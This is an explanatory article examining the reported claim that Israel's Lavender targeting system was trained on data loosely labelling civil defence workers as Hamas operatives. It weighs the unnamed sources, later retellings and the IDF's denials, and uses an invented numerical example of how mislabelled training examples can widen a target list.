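# The claim that Israel's Lavender system was trained on a loose definition of "Hamas operative"

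## What did the report say about Lavender's training data, and who said it?

Lavender is an Israeli military computer system that reportedly scores people in the Gaza Strip on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what the public knows about it goes back to one article, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an English-language outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and on its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Abraham quoted a man who had worked with the team that trained the system. The man said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data as examples of people to look for. Civil defence provides rescue, firefighting and similar emergency services for civilians, and in Gaza the Hamas government runs it.

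The remark matters because the law of armed conflict forbids direct attacks on civilians, and a system trained on data about rescue workers may select people who merely resemble them. It comes from a single unnamed source. Other officers in the same article discussed police, score thresholds and mistaken identifications, and people who retell the story tend to combine all of this into one charge about bad training data. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account and call Lavender a database.

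### The article and the system

Abraham drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had used AI firsthand to generate targets. He names none of them. He identifies some by letter (A., B., C.) and others only as "one source" or "another source", so a reader often cannot tell whether two unlettered remarks come from the same person. Before publication, Abraham shared the testimony with The Guardian, which ran *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). That story therefore relies on the same six accounts and adds no independent witness on the training data.

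In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast interview from late 2025, Abraham said that when he has only testimony for a weighty claim, he wants at least three sources, and often four or five. He attributes the remark about training data to one. Others may have confirmed it privately, but the Lavender article gives no indication that they did. According to the interview, Israeli law also requires the magazine to submit such articles to the military censor, who can remove lines, and forbids it to disclose what was removed. The article may therefore lack a detail about Lavender because no source knew it or because the censor removed it.

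The officers explained why the military wanted such a system. In earlier wars, a "human target" meant a senior commander. Before the military could approve an attack on him, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, find his address and establish when he was home. The lists contained a few dozen names. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. That made tens of thousands of people eligible, and Israeli intelligence did not know who most of them were. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," B., a senior officer, told Abraham, explaining that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

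Lavender's developers fed it information on known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), a smaller armed group. The system uses this training data to work out which characteristics the operatives share, then searches for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 that estimates how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) notes, in its summary of the published accounts, that officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed its staff to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, after a sample check that, according to the officers, found it 90 percent accurate.

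Abraham writes that Lavender was formally designed to mark suspected operatives in the two groups' military wings, including low-ranking ones. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so it employed many people who had nothing to do with its military wing. An officer could decide case by case whether each man on a list of a few dozen commanders belonged to the military wing, but with tens of thousands of names, much depended on the training examples the developers had chosen.

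Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians, most of them as junior militants. That figure does not show how many of them Israeli strikes killed, which the officers said they often did not know. B. said that the system reached 37,000 "at its peak" and that the numbers "changed all the time". The Guardian compared the figure with the pre-war American and Israeli estimate for Hamas's military wing, about 25,000 to 30,000 people. The gap is suggestive, but Lavender also looked for members of PIJ, so the difference is not a count of civilians.

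### Four remarks about who counted as an operative

Abraham paraphrases the source who had worked with the data science team as saying that data collected from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source does not consider militants, also went into the machine. The source said it bothered him that during training "they used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely". He added that they had "included people who were civil defense workers in the training dataset".

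It is unclear how the quote and the paraphrase fit together. The civil defence workers may be the ministry employees he had in mind, or they may be one group among several. A ministry of internal security presumably employs police too, so the training data could have included police records, but neither his quoted sentence nor Abraham's paraphrase mentions them. The word "loosely" implies that the team entered these people as examples of operatives, not as examples of ordinary residents for contrast. The paraphrase leaves this open.

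Abraham doesn't say how many rescue workers were in the training data or what share of it they made up, which is the largest gap in the claim. A dozen among several thousand fighters would be a minor flaw in the dataset, but a quarter or a third would change what the system was trained to find. The source's words are consistent with either case.

This source worked with the team that trained Lavender, so he could well have known whose data the team used and what it called those people. He is the article's best witness on that point. Abraham does not report what the source's job was or when he did it. The timing matters somewhat because, according to The Guardian, developers in Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters during the first weeks of the war. We therefore don't know whether the dataset he objected to was the one behind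 the lists that officers later used.

He also argued that training a system on the communication profiles of the ministry's employees would make it more likely to pick out civilians by mistake when the army ran it over the whole population. "You're including many people with a civilian communication profile as potential targets," he told Abraham. He said this should worry even someone who thinks the employees deserve to die. The argument does not depend on his own view that the employees were civilians, because the people at risk are third parties whose phone habits happen to look like theirs. He was inferring how such a system would behave, and he describes no test that measured the effect and no strike that resulted from it.

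B., an officer who used Lavender's output, said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them his colleagues attacked at a lower threshold. He said the size of the list depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times the military defined an operative "more broadly", and then the machine brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them: "They help the Hamas government, but they don't really endanger soldiers."

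B. had just been talking about lowering the score, so "defined more broadly" most naturally means a lower threshold, though he could also have meant a change in the definition itself. He does not mention training data. He also spoke well of Lavender, telling Abraham that it had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His complaint here is about wasted munitions, so it is hard to attribute the remark to a wish to discredit the system.

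Abraham paraphrases "sources", without saying how many, as explaining that Lavender sometimes wrongly marked people whose communication patterns resembled those of known operatives. The typical mistakes they listed were police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. These officers treat marking a civil defence worker as an error. That seems inconsistent with the remark about training, because if the team had entered civil defence workers as operatives, a system that marked another one would be doing what it was trained to do.

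In the last of the four remarks, a source whom Abraham describes as critical of Lavender's inaccuracy asked how close to Hamas a person has to be before a machine counts him as affiliated. "It's a vague boundary," he said, and gave two hard cases: someone who draws no salary from Hamas but helps it with all sorts of things, and someone who used to belong and has left. Neither example is a civil defence worker or a policeman. Anyone trying to define membership would face this difficulty, with or without a machine, and he did not say where Lavender's developers had set the boundary.

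A civil defence worker could end up on the list in three ways. In B.'s account, somebody had broadened the criteria. In the list of mistakes, the man's phone use resembled a militant's. In the account of the training, the data had already labelled people like him as militants. These may all be true, and the loose label would help explain the other two, but no officer in the article connects it to the civil defence personnel B. saw on his screen. Police appear only in B.'s remark and the list of mistakes, so a claim that the developers trained Lavender on police officers goes beyond what Abraham's sources are on record as saying.

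### How early retellings changed it

The two remarks are easy to merge because the one about training comes directly after B.'s in the article. Within a day, Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, a column for Fortune, had shortened the remark about training to one sentence, writing that the dataset "also included some Palestinian civil defense workers". Meyer left out the ministry employees and the word "loosely". The sentence also follows one credited to "multiple sources within Israeli intelligence", so readers can't tell that the claim came from a single person. Meyer does warn that Fortune could not verify the accounts. In the same passage, Meyer writes that Lavender was trained on photos, cellular information and social media connections. In Abraham's article, that list comes from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, who was describing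 what a "target machine" ought to use and did not mention Lavender by name.

A week after the article, Taylor Owen left out a different part of the account in a video commentary, GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*. Owen includes the one source, his work with the training team and his inference about civilians, but omits the civil defence workers. He also changes some details. In the article, the data was collected from ministry employees, and the source did not himself consider these people militants. Owen says that the data "came from" the ministry and that the people "aren't considered militants". The transcript also puts Abraham's paraphrase in quotation marks, as if it were the source's own words. Owen then treats a prediction about the system as an observed result. He says that civilians being hit "does appear to be what's happening" and cites the 90 percent accuracy figure, which no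 officer had linked to the choice of training examples.

The Guardian printed B.'s remark in full but left out the one about training. It also said that the accounts in +972 and Local Call do not include details about "the specific kinds of data" used to train the algorithm. That is fair if it refers to kinds of input, such as call records or photographs, which Abraham's sources do not list, but wrong if it refers to whose data was used, since Abraham had published a little about that. Readers who learned about Lavender from the Guardian, or from outlets that took the story from it, such as Arab News in *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, would have read that civil defence workers turned up among the targets but nothing about how the developers had labelled their training examples.

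B.'s remark has also changed in retelling. In *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal commentary published by the Lieber Institute in autumn 2025, the lawyer Emelie Andersin attributes the lowered bar to "inside sources", while Abraham attributes it to one officer. Abraham wrote that Lavender had marked "as many as" 37,000 people, but Andersin turns this maximum into a minimum, writing that it generated "at least" 37,000 recommendations.

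## How would a loose label lead to the wrong people being marked?

The source who worked with Lavender's training team predicted that if developers included civil defence workers among the examples of operatives, the system would also pick out people who were neither. Outsiders cannot test this on Lavender itself, but they can work through the arithmetic, which supports his prediction under some conditions but not others.

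### Learning from known members

Based on a lecture by a Unit 8200 officer, Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. This method suits anyone who knows some members of a group and has records on a large population, but has no list of known non-members. Israeli intelligence was in roughly this position in October 2023, because it had no quick way to confirm that a given man was not a militant.

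Developers start with the known members, the "positives", and describe each one by features, which are facts a computer can extract from the person's records. Features suggested in the 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. A program then finds combinations of features that are common among the positives but rare in the general population. It scores and ranks everybody by how closely they resemble the positives, and officers apply their threshold to the ranking.

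To compute the scores, the program usually treats unlabelled people as non-members, even though some are members. This does limited damage. On pre-war estimates of the size of Hamas's military wing, the assumption is wrong for little more than 1 percent of Gaza's residents. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) notes that under mild conditions this shortcut gives an optimal classifier, because it ranks people in the same order as a system trained on confirmed members and confirmed non-members.

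Human Rights Watch writes that, because so much of the data is unconfirmed, the process relies "to a large degree on unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too strong as a description of the ranking, but it is a better criticism of the confidence people place in the result. Without confirmed non-members, developers cannot directly measure how often the system marks a civilian. Jain and colleagues show how to estimate this, but the calculation requires knowing what share of the population belongs to the group.

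In positive-unlabelled learning, the raw score only ranks people. Unless the developers had converted it into a probability, using an estimate of how many militants there were, an officer could not infer that 80 out of 100 people with a score of 80 were militants. The score is easy to misread this way because Abraham's sources describe a rating from 1 to 100, and the NZ Herald describes a percentage score. The legal scholar Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, reads the rating as a probability.

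### What the wrong examples do

All of this assumes that the positives really are members. *A Novel Perspective for Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noisy Labels* (2021) describes the labelled data as clean, containing only positive samples. Rainer Rehak, a German computer scientist, makes the same assumption about Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the news site netzpolitik.org. He says the system starts from "a few actually confirmed cases of militants". If Abraham's source is right, some of those cases were not confirmed militants.

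Suppose that a share *e* of the people labelled "Hamas operative" are civil defence workers and the rest are militants. Take any communication profile *x*, meaning a pattern of calls, contacts and movements. Its frequency among the training examples is then

g(x) = (1 − e) · m(x) + e · s(x)

where m(x) is how common the profile is among militants and s(x) how common it is among civil defence workers. The score depends on how g(x) compares with the profile's frequency in the whole population. If rescue workers often have a profile that militants rarely have, the second term raises its score. It does so for everyone with that profile, including people who belong to neither group.

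Jain and colleagues use almost the same formula, writing 1 − β for *e*, but they assume that the mislabelled examples come at random from everyone outside the group. Such mistakes are spread thinly across the population, and their equations imply that the scores keep the same order as long as members are more common among the examples than in the population. Civil defence workers are not a random sample. They presumably call one another and their dispatchers a great deal, and they travel to places that have just been bombed. Mislabelling them therefore adds a second pattern to the one the developers wanted the system to learn.

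Machine-learning researchers knew of the general problem well before the war. *A Robust Ensemble Approach to Learn From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014) recommends specialised methods when the positive set contains many outliers. Such methods might have helped if the developers thought the rescue workers were mislabelled, but developers who thought the label was correct would have had no reason to use them.

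Human Rights Watch raises a similar concern for a different reason. It notes that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly and have used such definitions to ban Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank. It argues that civilians would be at greater risk if developers used similar definitions to train Lavender. This argument is conditional, so it makes the source's account more plausible but does not confirm it.

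### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the mechanism applies to Lavender. A territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are militants, 10,000 work for the ministry or civil defence, and 970,000 do neither. Each person has one of three communication profiles, A, B or C. Among militants, 80 percent have profile A, 15 percent have B and 5 percent have C. The corresponding shares are 10, 80 and 10 percent for the staff, and 0.1, 1 and 98.9 percent for everyone else.

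A profile's score is the number of labelled examples with that profile divided by the number of people in the territory with it. The system marks every profile that scores at least a quarter of the top score. In one version, the developers use 1,000 militants as examples. In the other, they use 800 militants and 200 staff, all labelled as operatives, so *e* is 0.2.

| Profile | Militants | Staff | Others | All | Score per 1,000 people, militants only | Score per 1,000 people, staff included |
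|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16,000 | 1,000 | 970 | 17,970 | 44.5 | 36.7 |
| B | 3,000 | 8,000 | 9,700 | 20,700 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 959,330 | 961,330 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

If the examples are all militants, profile B scores about a sixth as high as profile A and falls below the threshold. The system then marks only the 17,970 people with profile A, 89 percent of whom are militants.

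With the 200 staff included, B's score rises to more than a third of A's, and B passes. The system now marks 38,670 people, of whom 49 percent are militants. It gains 3,000 militants and 8,000 staff, but also 9,700 people who are neither, which brings their number on the list to 10,670. These are the people the source was worried about. Nobody labelled them, but they have the same phone habits as the staff, and they outnumber the staff on the list because they come from a population nearly a hundred times larger.

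A check of the list might not expose this. If the checkers, like the developers, regard ministry and civil defence staff as operatives, they will count 28,000 of the 38,670 people on it as correctly marked, including 9,000 civilians, and report a precision of 72 percent.

### When the label matters

The result depends heavily on how officers set the threshold. In both versions A scores highest, then B, then C, so if commanders had asked for a list of fixed length, say the top 17,970 people, they would have got the same names whichever examples the developers had used. In this example, B would overtake A only if the staff made up more than about 53 percent of the training examples.

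B. described lowering the threshold on days without enough targets, which is closer to filling a quota than to applying a fixed standard. The loose label does less harm under a quota, but it would still do some. A real system has far more than three profiles, and many would have nearly equal scores, so even a small distortion could change who makes the list.

A low threshold can also mark the wrong people, even if the label is strict. If officers using the version trained only on militants lowered the threshold far enough to include profile B, they would get exactly the same 38,670 people. So the civil defence personnel whom B. saw when the military defined an operative "more broadly" do not show that the training data was at fault.

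The effect also depends on how many people were mislabelled. If fewer than about 95 of the 1,000 examples are staff, profile B stays below the threshold and the list does not change. Above that number, the list more than doubles. The source does not give the proportion of mislabelled people in Lavender's training data, so the effect there could have been large or nil.

The effect of the label also depends on how differently rescue workers and militants use their phones. If both groups used them in exactly the same way, mislabelling rescue workers would not change the scores, but a system trained on correct labels would also mark most of the rescue workers. If rescue workers used their phones like everybody else, nearly all their examples would fall under profile C, where 200 of them would have little effect among hundreds of thousands of people. The label does most harm when rescue workers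 have a distinctive profile that a modest number of other civilians share. That is plausible for people who work for a government ministry and deal with the public, but no published data shows it.

### The 90 percent check

The best-known figure for Lavender's reliability comes from a check made before its wholesale use, in which intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. According to Abraham, they found "90 percent accuracy in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas". This figure measures precision, the share of marked people who belong to the category. It does not show how many militants Lavender missed.

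The sample was large enough for its purpose. A result of 90 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points with 300 cases and about 2.6 with 500. If the checkers judged every case correctly, the true figure for the list they sampled was probably between 87 and 93 percent.

It is less clear whether the checkers were testing for affiliation with Hamas or for membership of its military wing. Later in the article, Abraham treats the other 10 percent as people who were "not members of the Hamas military wing at all". But a firefighter on the Hamas government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. If the checkers counted such people as correctly marked, then fewer than 90 percent of those marked belonged to the military wing. The checkers may instead have applied the strict test, and "affiliation" may just be Abraham's shorthand. The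 officers' own list of typical mistakes includes police and civil defence workers, which suggests that at least some of them used the narrower category.

Abraham does not report what evidence the checkers used. If they consulted the same surveillance records as Lavender, they would have tended to repeat its errors, and a larger sample would not have helped.

Even a sound result applies only to the threshold in force at the time. Wolf explains why with an invented case in which 99 percent of the people who fully match a target profile are real targets, but half of the real targets do not fully match it. A commander who wants to find the missing half has to accept partial matches, and more civilians match partially than fully. In the example above, when the system is trained only on militants, lowering the threshold to include profile B cuts precision from 89 to 49 percent, because only about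 14 percent of the people added are militants.

No officer in Abraham's article mentions a second sample check at the lower thresholds B. described. B. said his colleagues did checks at first, but that "at some point we relied on the automatic system" and confirmed only that the target was a man. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a wider pattern of militaries adopting AI faster than they test it.

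### What "10 percent error" leaves out

Later writers usually report the result as an error rate. RUSI refers to a "10% misidentification rate", which suggests that Lavender confused one person with another, but the figure covers every kind of mistake the checkers recognised. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, gives a "10% identification error margin". An error margin normally means the uncertainty around an estimate, but here the 10 percent is the estimate. The paper also lists loose definitions of a target as a factor separate from the error figure, although the definition determines which cases count as errors.

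Some people apply the 10 percent rate to the whole list of 37,000. In the Reddit post *AI targeting systems have made war crimes structurally unaccountable*, Large-Reporter-1746 does this and concludes that the military marked about 3,700 people with "zero militant connection". But Abraham wrote that Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none at all, so he did not claim that the whole 10 percent had no connection. The rate also comes from one early sample, while the list reached 37,000 only at its peak, possibly at a different threshold.

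The 3,700 figure also doesn't measure wrongful deaths. As a death count, it would be too high in one respect, because Israel did not kill everyone Lavender marked. But Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, who interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for a documentary, write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. The figure is about marking, so it does not count the people who died in those strikes.

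The same is true of relatives and neighbours killed alongside a target whom Lavender had marked correctly. Two of the officers in the Lavender article said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. At that ratio, bystander deaths could far exceed deaths of people marked by mistake. An error-free Lavender would not have prevented the killing of suspected junior operatives together with their families, which Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, regards as the defining feature of the war.

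### Phones that changed hands

B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when an operative gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The air force would then bomb that man in his house with his family. These mistakes had nothing to do with the training examples.

Better labels would not prevent errors that arise when a militant gives his phone to someone else. The system may correctly score the phone's history as a militant's, but another person is now carrying it. Wolf distinguishes between classifying a person as a target and identifying the individual whom the military then finds and attacks. A mistake about who holds a phone can occur at either stage. The officers' remaining safeguard, listening for a man's voice, might catch the error if an operative had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

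Human Rights Watch considers a mobile phone an unreliable way to identify a person, especially in a war zone, where people may suddenly change numbers or devices. The Unit 8200 commander's book lists frequent changes of phone and address as grounds for suspicion. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes within 24 hours. If Lavender used those features, the evacuation would have made many civilians look more like militants, even if every label was correct.

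B.'s remark is good evidence that phone errors were common. It is weaker evidence that labelling errors were rare, because he gives no count and an officer would find labelling errors harder to notice. An officer who heard a stranger's voice on an operative's phone could suspect a mistake, but would have no such sign if a civilian had scored highly because he used his phone like a rescue worker. B. also may not have counted the rescue workers as mistakes, since he attributed their appearance to a broader definition of an operative.

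## What does the Israeli military deny, and what other evidence is there?

In its main statements since April 2024, the IDF has denied that a machine chooses whom to bomb, that Lavender produces a list of people to attack, and that analysts approve its output with little or no scrutiny. It has neither confirmed nor denied that the training data included civil defence workers. The IDF presumably has a record of whom Lavender's developers labelled as operatives, but it has not published one.

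### The statements of April 2024

In a reply to +972 and Local Call that Abraham printed in his article, the IDF denied using AI to incriminate people, meaning to designate them as targets. It called the systems "auxiliary tools" for officers and said that an analyst must independently examine every target. This addresses the claim by officers that they had spent about 20 seconds on each name.

The IDF went further in its reply to The Guardian, writing that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It also denied using one to predict who is a terrorist. This contradicts the central allegation that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants. If the denial is true, the dispute about training data is moot, because a system that makes no predictions needs no training data.

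In the same reply, the IDF said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on "the military operatives of terrorist organizations". It added that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", which answers the report of 37,000 potential targets. Because of the word "confirmed", this denial does not rule out a list of suspects, which is roughly what Abraham's sources had described.

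The IDF also told The Guardian that it considers a person a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participate in hostilities. A rescue worker who fits neither description falls outside that definition, so the official standard is stricter than the one Abraham's source said the training team had used. But it is a standard for approving targets, and the IDF did not say that its developers had applied it to their training examples.

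UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani repeated on social media that Lavender was "a mere database" and "not a list of operatives eligible for attack". He added that every target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander. UPI found the distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of Hamas members would be a list of potential targets. The distinction would make sense if the database also holds people whose membership is doubtful, but their safety would then depend on the analysts' checks, which the officers described as perfunctory.

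Shoshani said the database covered "operatives in terrorist organizations", while the earlier reply to The Guardian had specified "military operatives". Israel designates the whole of Hamas as a terrorist organisation, so his phrase could include a ministry employee, unlike the earlier one. The difference may only reflect hasty drafting, but the same ambiguity bothered Abraham's source.

### Colonel Yoav's lecture

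The strongest outside evidence that the IDF had a system like Lavender comes from one of its own officers. In February 2023, eight months before the war, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, whom the press identified only as Colonel Yoav, spoke at a Tel Aviv University conference. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that could "locate dangerous people" when given a list of dangerous people who had already been incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. He also said that the unit's AI tools had helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, and that the unit had updated the system about 150 times during the operation.

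Ynetnews instead reported that the system had picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants", which is a different task from finding unknown militants. Human Rights Watch's analysis of the presentation supports the Israel Defense version. The officer spoke of "finding new terrorists", and the method was positive-unlabelled learning, which uses a group's known members to find others.

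After the lecture resurfaced in April 2024, the IDF told The Guardian that the lecture did not contradict its earlier denial, because the military's AI systems do not "choose targets". That is a narrower claim than the denial it had issued days before. In the IDF's vocabulary, only an analyst can formally identify a target, so a program that suggests names does not "identify" anyone. On this reading, the first half of the denial can be reconciled with the lecture. The second half, about predicting whether a person is a terrorist, is much harder to reconcile with a tool for finding new terrorists, unless Unit 8200 had stopped using it by 2024.

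Human Rights Watch identifies this tool as Lavender, or a system built on the same technology, but does not present that identification as confirmed. It does say it confirmed that the military uses a tool with the functions of "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

The lecture therefore supports Abraham's sources on whether such a system existed, and Colonel Yoav had no reason at the time to play it down. It does not show how the developers of Lavender labelled their training examples. If anything, the phrase "previously incriminated" suggests that in 2021 they used people analysts had already judged to be militants, a stricter practice than the one Abraham's source described. But the army used that system to find commanders. In October 2023 it wanted tens of thousands of junior operatives, and a unit that could update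 its system 150 times in one short operation could also have changed the training examples.

### The IDF's longer account

The fullest official description of Lavender is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF rejects as "completely false" the claim that its tools use AI to "autonomously select strike targets". Abraham's officers had made a slightly different claim, that people approved the machine's choices while barely checking them.

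The rest of the article answers them, at least on what the rules require. A standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate requires a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An analyst may not rely solely on a person's inclusion in Lavender. These rules are relevant evidence, but they cannot show whether analysts followed them in the few weeks the officers were describing, when, by their account, the army had let its staff adopt Lavender's lists wholesale.

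The IDF says that Habsora, or "the Gospel", its system for finding buildings to attack, "suggests" objects for an analyst to investigate. It says that Lavender organises and connects existing data about operatives, but does not describe Lavender as recommending people.

The IDF comes closest to addressing training data when it writes that its tools draw on sources that intelligence analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". On this account, people decided the categories. Abraham's source also blamed people, not the machine, for the loose use of "Hamas operative". The IDF does not list the categories or say whether ministry employees and fighters are in the same one.

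The military also says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data. That would help with phones that have changed hands, but less with deciding whom to label an operative. An analyst can verify that a man works for civil defence and that a certain phone is his without settling whether he should be called an operative.

### Other investigations

In December 2024, The Washington Post published an investigation of the military's AI program. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, senior IDF figures had disagreed about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and about whether the systems' recommendations received enough scrutiny. This suggests that officers other than those who spoke to Abraham also had doubts about the checking. The IDF told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that such tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy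 of the human-led process".

The New York Times reported the same month that an order of 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even one on junior militants. This supports a different claim in Abraham's article, about the bystander deaths the army would accept. Neither that finding nor the dispute among senior officers shows whom the developers put in the training data.

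A later leak provides indirect evidence about the labels. In 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian obtained figures from an Israeli military intelligence database of people the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and PIJ. The database held 47,653 names, according to *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, AURDIP's repost of the +972 report. The outlets' sources said the list came from the groups' own internal documents, which the journalists could not verify.

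The total weakens the argument that Lavender marked too many people. Lavender's peak of 37,000 looks excessive beside the pre-war estimate for Hamas's military wing, but not beside a list of more than 47,000 for the two groups together. The total doesn't show whether Lavender marked the right people. If the captured documents are sound, comparing the two lists name by name would be a far better test of that than the early check of a few hundred people, but Lavender's list is not public.

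### "NAZA"

Abraham and Szor's documentary "NAZA", named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the special jury prize. It features 24 soldiers, four times as many as the Lavender article. The directors wrote in +972 Magazine that they had published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so not all 24 are new witnesses, and some of the original six officers may be among them. The Guardian produced the film, so it can't serve as an outside check on it.

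A documentary on the Gaza war by Israeli filmmakers does not appear to add evidence about Lavender's training labels. *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* (Bahr, 2026) quotes Szor as saying that viewers can hear "the people who designed and operated those systems". One of them could be the man who worked with Lavender's training team, or a colleague who could corroborate him. But Amir Bogen (2026), who reviewed the film in Hebrew for Ynet, writes that most of the interviewees had directed aircraft using live information about where Hamas operatives were. The directors' account focuses on surveillance, the bombing of family homes and the army's advance knowledge of how many civilians would die.

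The IDF rejected the film the day after its premiere. It said that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or even whether they had served, and that only humans select and approve strikes. Two weeks later, a military official told i24NEWS (2026) that all the interviewees had served in the first of seven stages of targeting, with no access to the later ones. That claim is odd given the IDF's earlier doubt that they had served at all, though the official may have inferred the stage from what they described.

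The IDF developed this argument in a formal rebuttal on 1 October. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military argued that an intelligence soldier may remember a preliminary estimate of the civilians near a target without knowing what precautions officers took later. This is a reasonable objection to testimony about final decisions to strike, but it has little force against testimony about training, which takes place before any of the seven stages. A man who worked with the data scientists is a better witness on training than the commander who approves an attack.

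Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists the rebuttal's seven points. Three bear on Lavender:

- Binding directives distinguish between "military operatives and uninvolved civilians".
- Artificial intelligence "has never independently selected targets to strike".
- Lavender is "not a database of targets approved to strike" but one that assists analysts.

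None of the seven is about training data. The first comes closest because it is about who counts as a civilian, but the IDF does not say how it classifies a firefighter employed by the Hamas government. He is not a military operative, and whether he is "uninvolved" depends on what the IDF means by the word.

The IDF also complained that the film cites no directives or records made at the time, and gives no dates or places for the strikes it describes. The same criticism could be made of the remark about Lavender's training. The military had not been able to study the film when it responded. It said the filmmakers had refused it a copy, so it had relied on public reporting and a representative who attended a screening. The Guardian put the film online free of charge on 7 December 2026. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026),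 the IDF disputed the film's allegations again.

### Can both accounts be true?

The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott thinks the accounts of the IDF and the officers can largely be reconciled. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he argues that the IDF was describing what its tools were designed for and how targeting should work, while the officers were describing what happened under pressure. This fits most of the evidence, but not the IDF's flat denial that it uses a system to predict who is a terrorist, because that denial concerns what the tool does rather than how staff used it.

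Elliott uses the IDF's own announcements to argue that the checks were hasty. The air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. This argument doesn't depend on unnamed sources, but some of those targets would have been approved before the war, and the 100 hours ended more than a week before the army reportedly adopted Lavender's lists wholesale. The figures are therefore evidence of general haste, but they don't show how analysts treated the names Lavender gave them.

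Elliott also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say the tools belong to "a very preliminary" part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations, and Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send them back.

Elliott can offer only a hypothetical about the labels. He imagines a model that looks for men of fighting age connected to anyone in Hamas's "political, military or administrative apparatus", and says that killing someone on that basis alone would be criminal. He says the real search parameters are unknown. He also assumes that people write down the attributes of a Hamas member for the machine to match. If Lavender learns from examples, the choice of examples does much to determine which attributes it looks for, and a broad choice could produce a similarly broad model even if nobody wrote the criteria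 down.

In a comment below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that Elliott had treated press reports as established fact. He wrote that unnamed sources might or might not be unbiased and well informed. He also pointed out that not every target file requires a lawyer's review, which weakens the argument based on the number of lawyers. His warning about unnamed sources matters most for the training data, because only one officer described the labels, whereas several described cursory checks. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* also relies on unnamed sources, defending the military largely with things the newspaper "has learned".

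The amount of later coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. UPI wrote that The Guardian had "confirmed" the +972 report, but both outlets relied on accounts from the same six officers. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak cites the Lavender article as his source on what data feeds the system. His co-author, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, says the Israeli military describes Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants, but in its published statements the military calls it a database.

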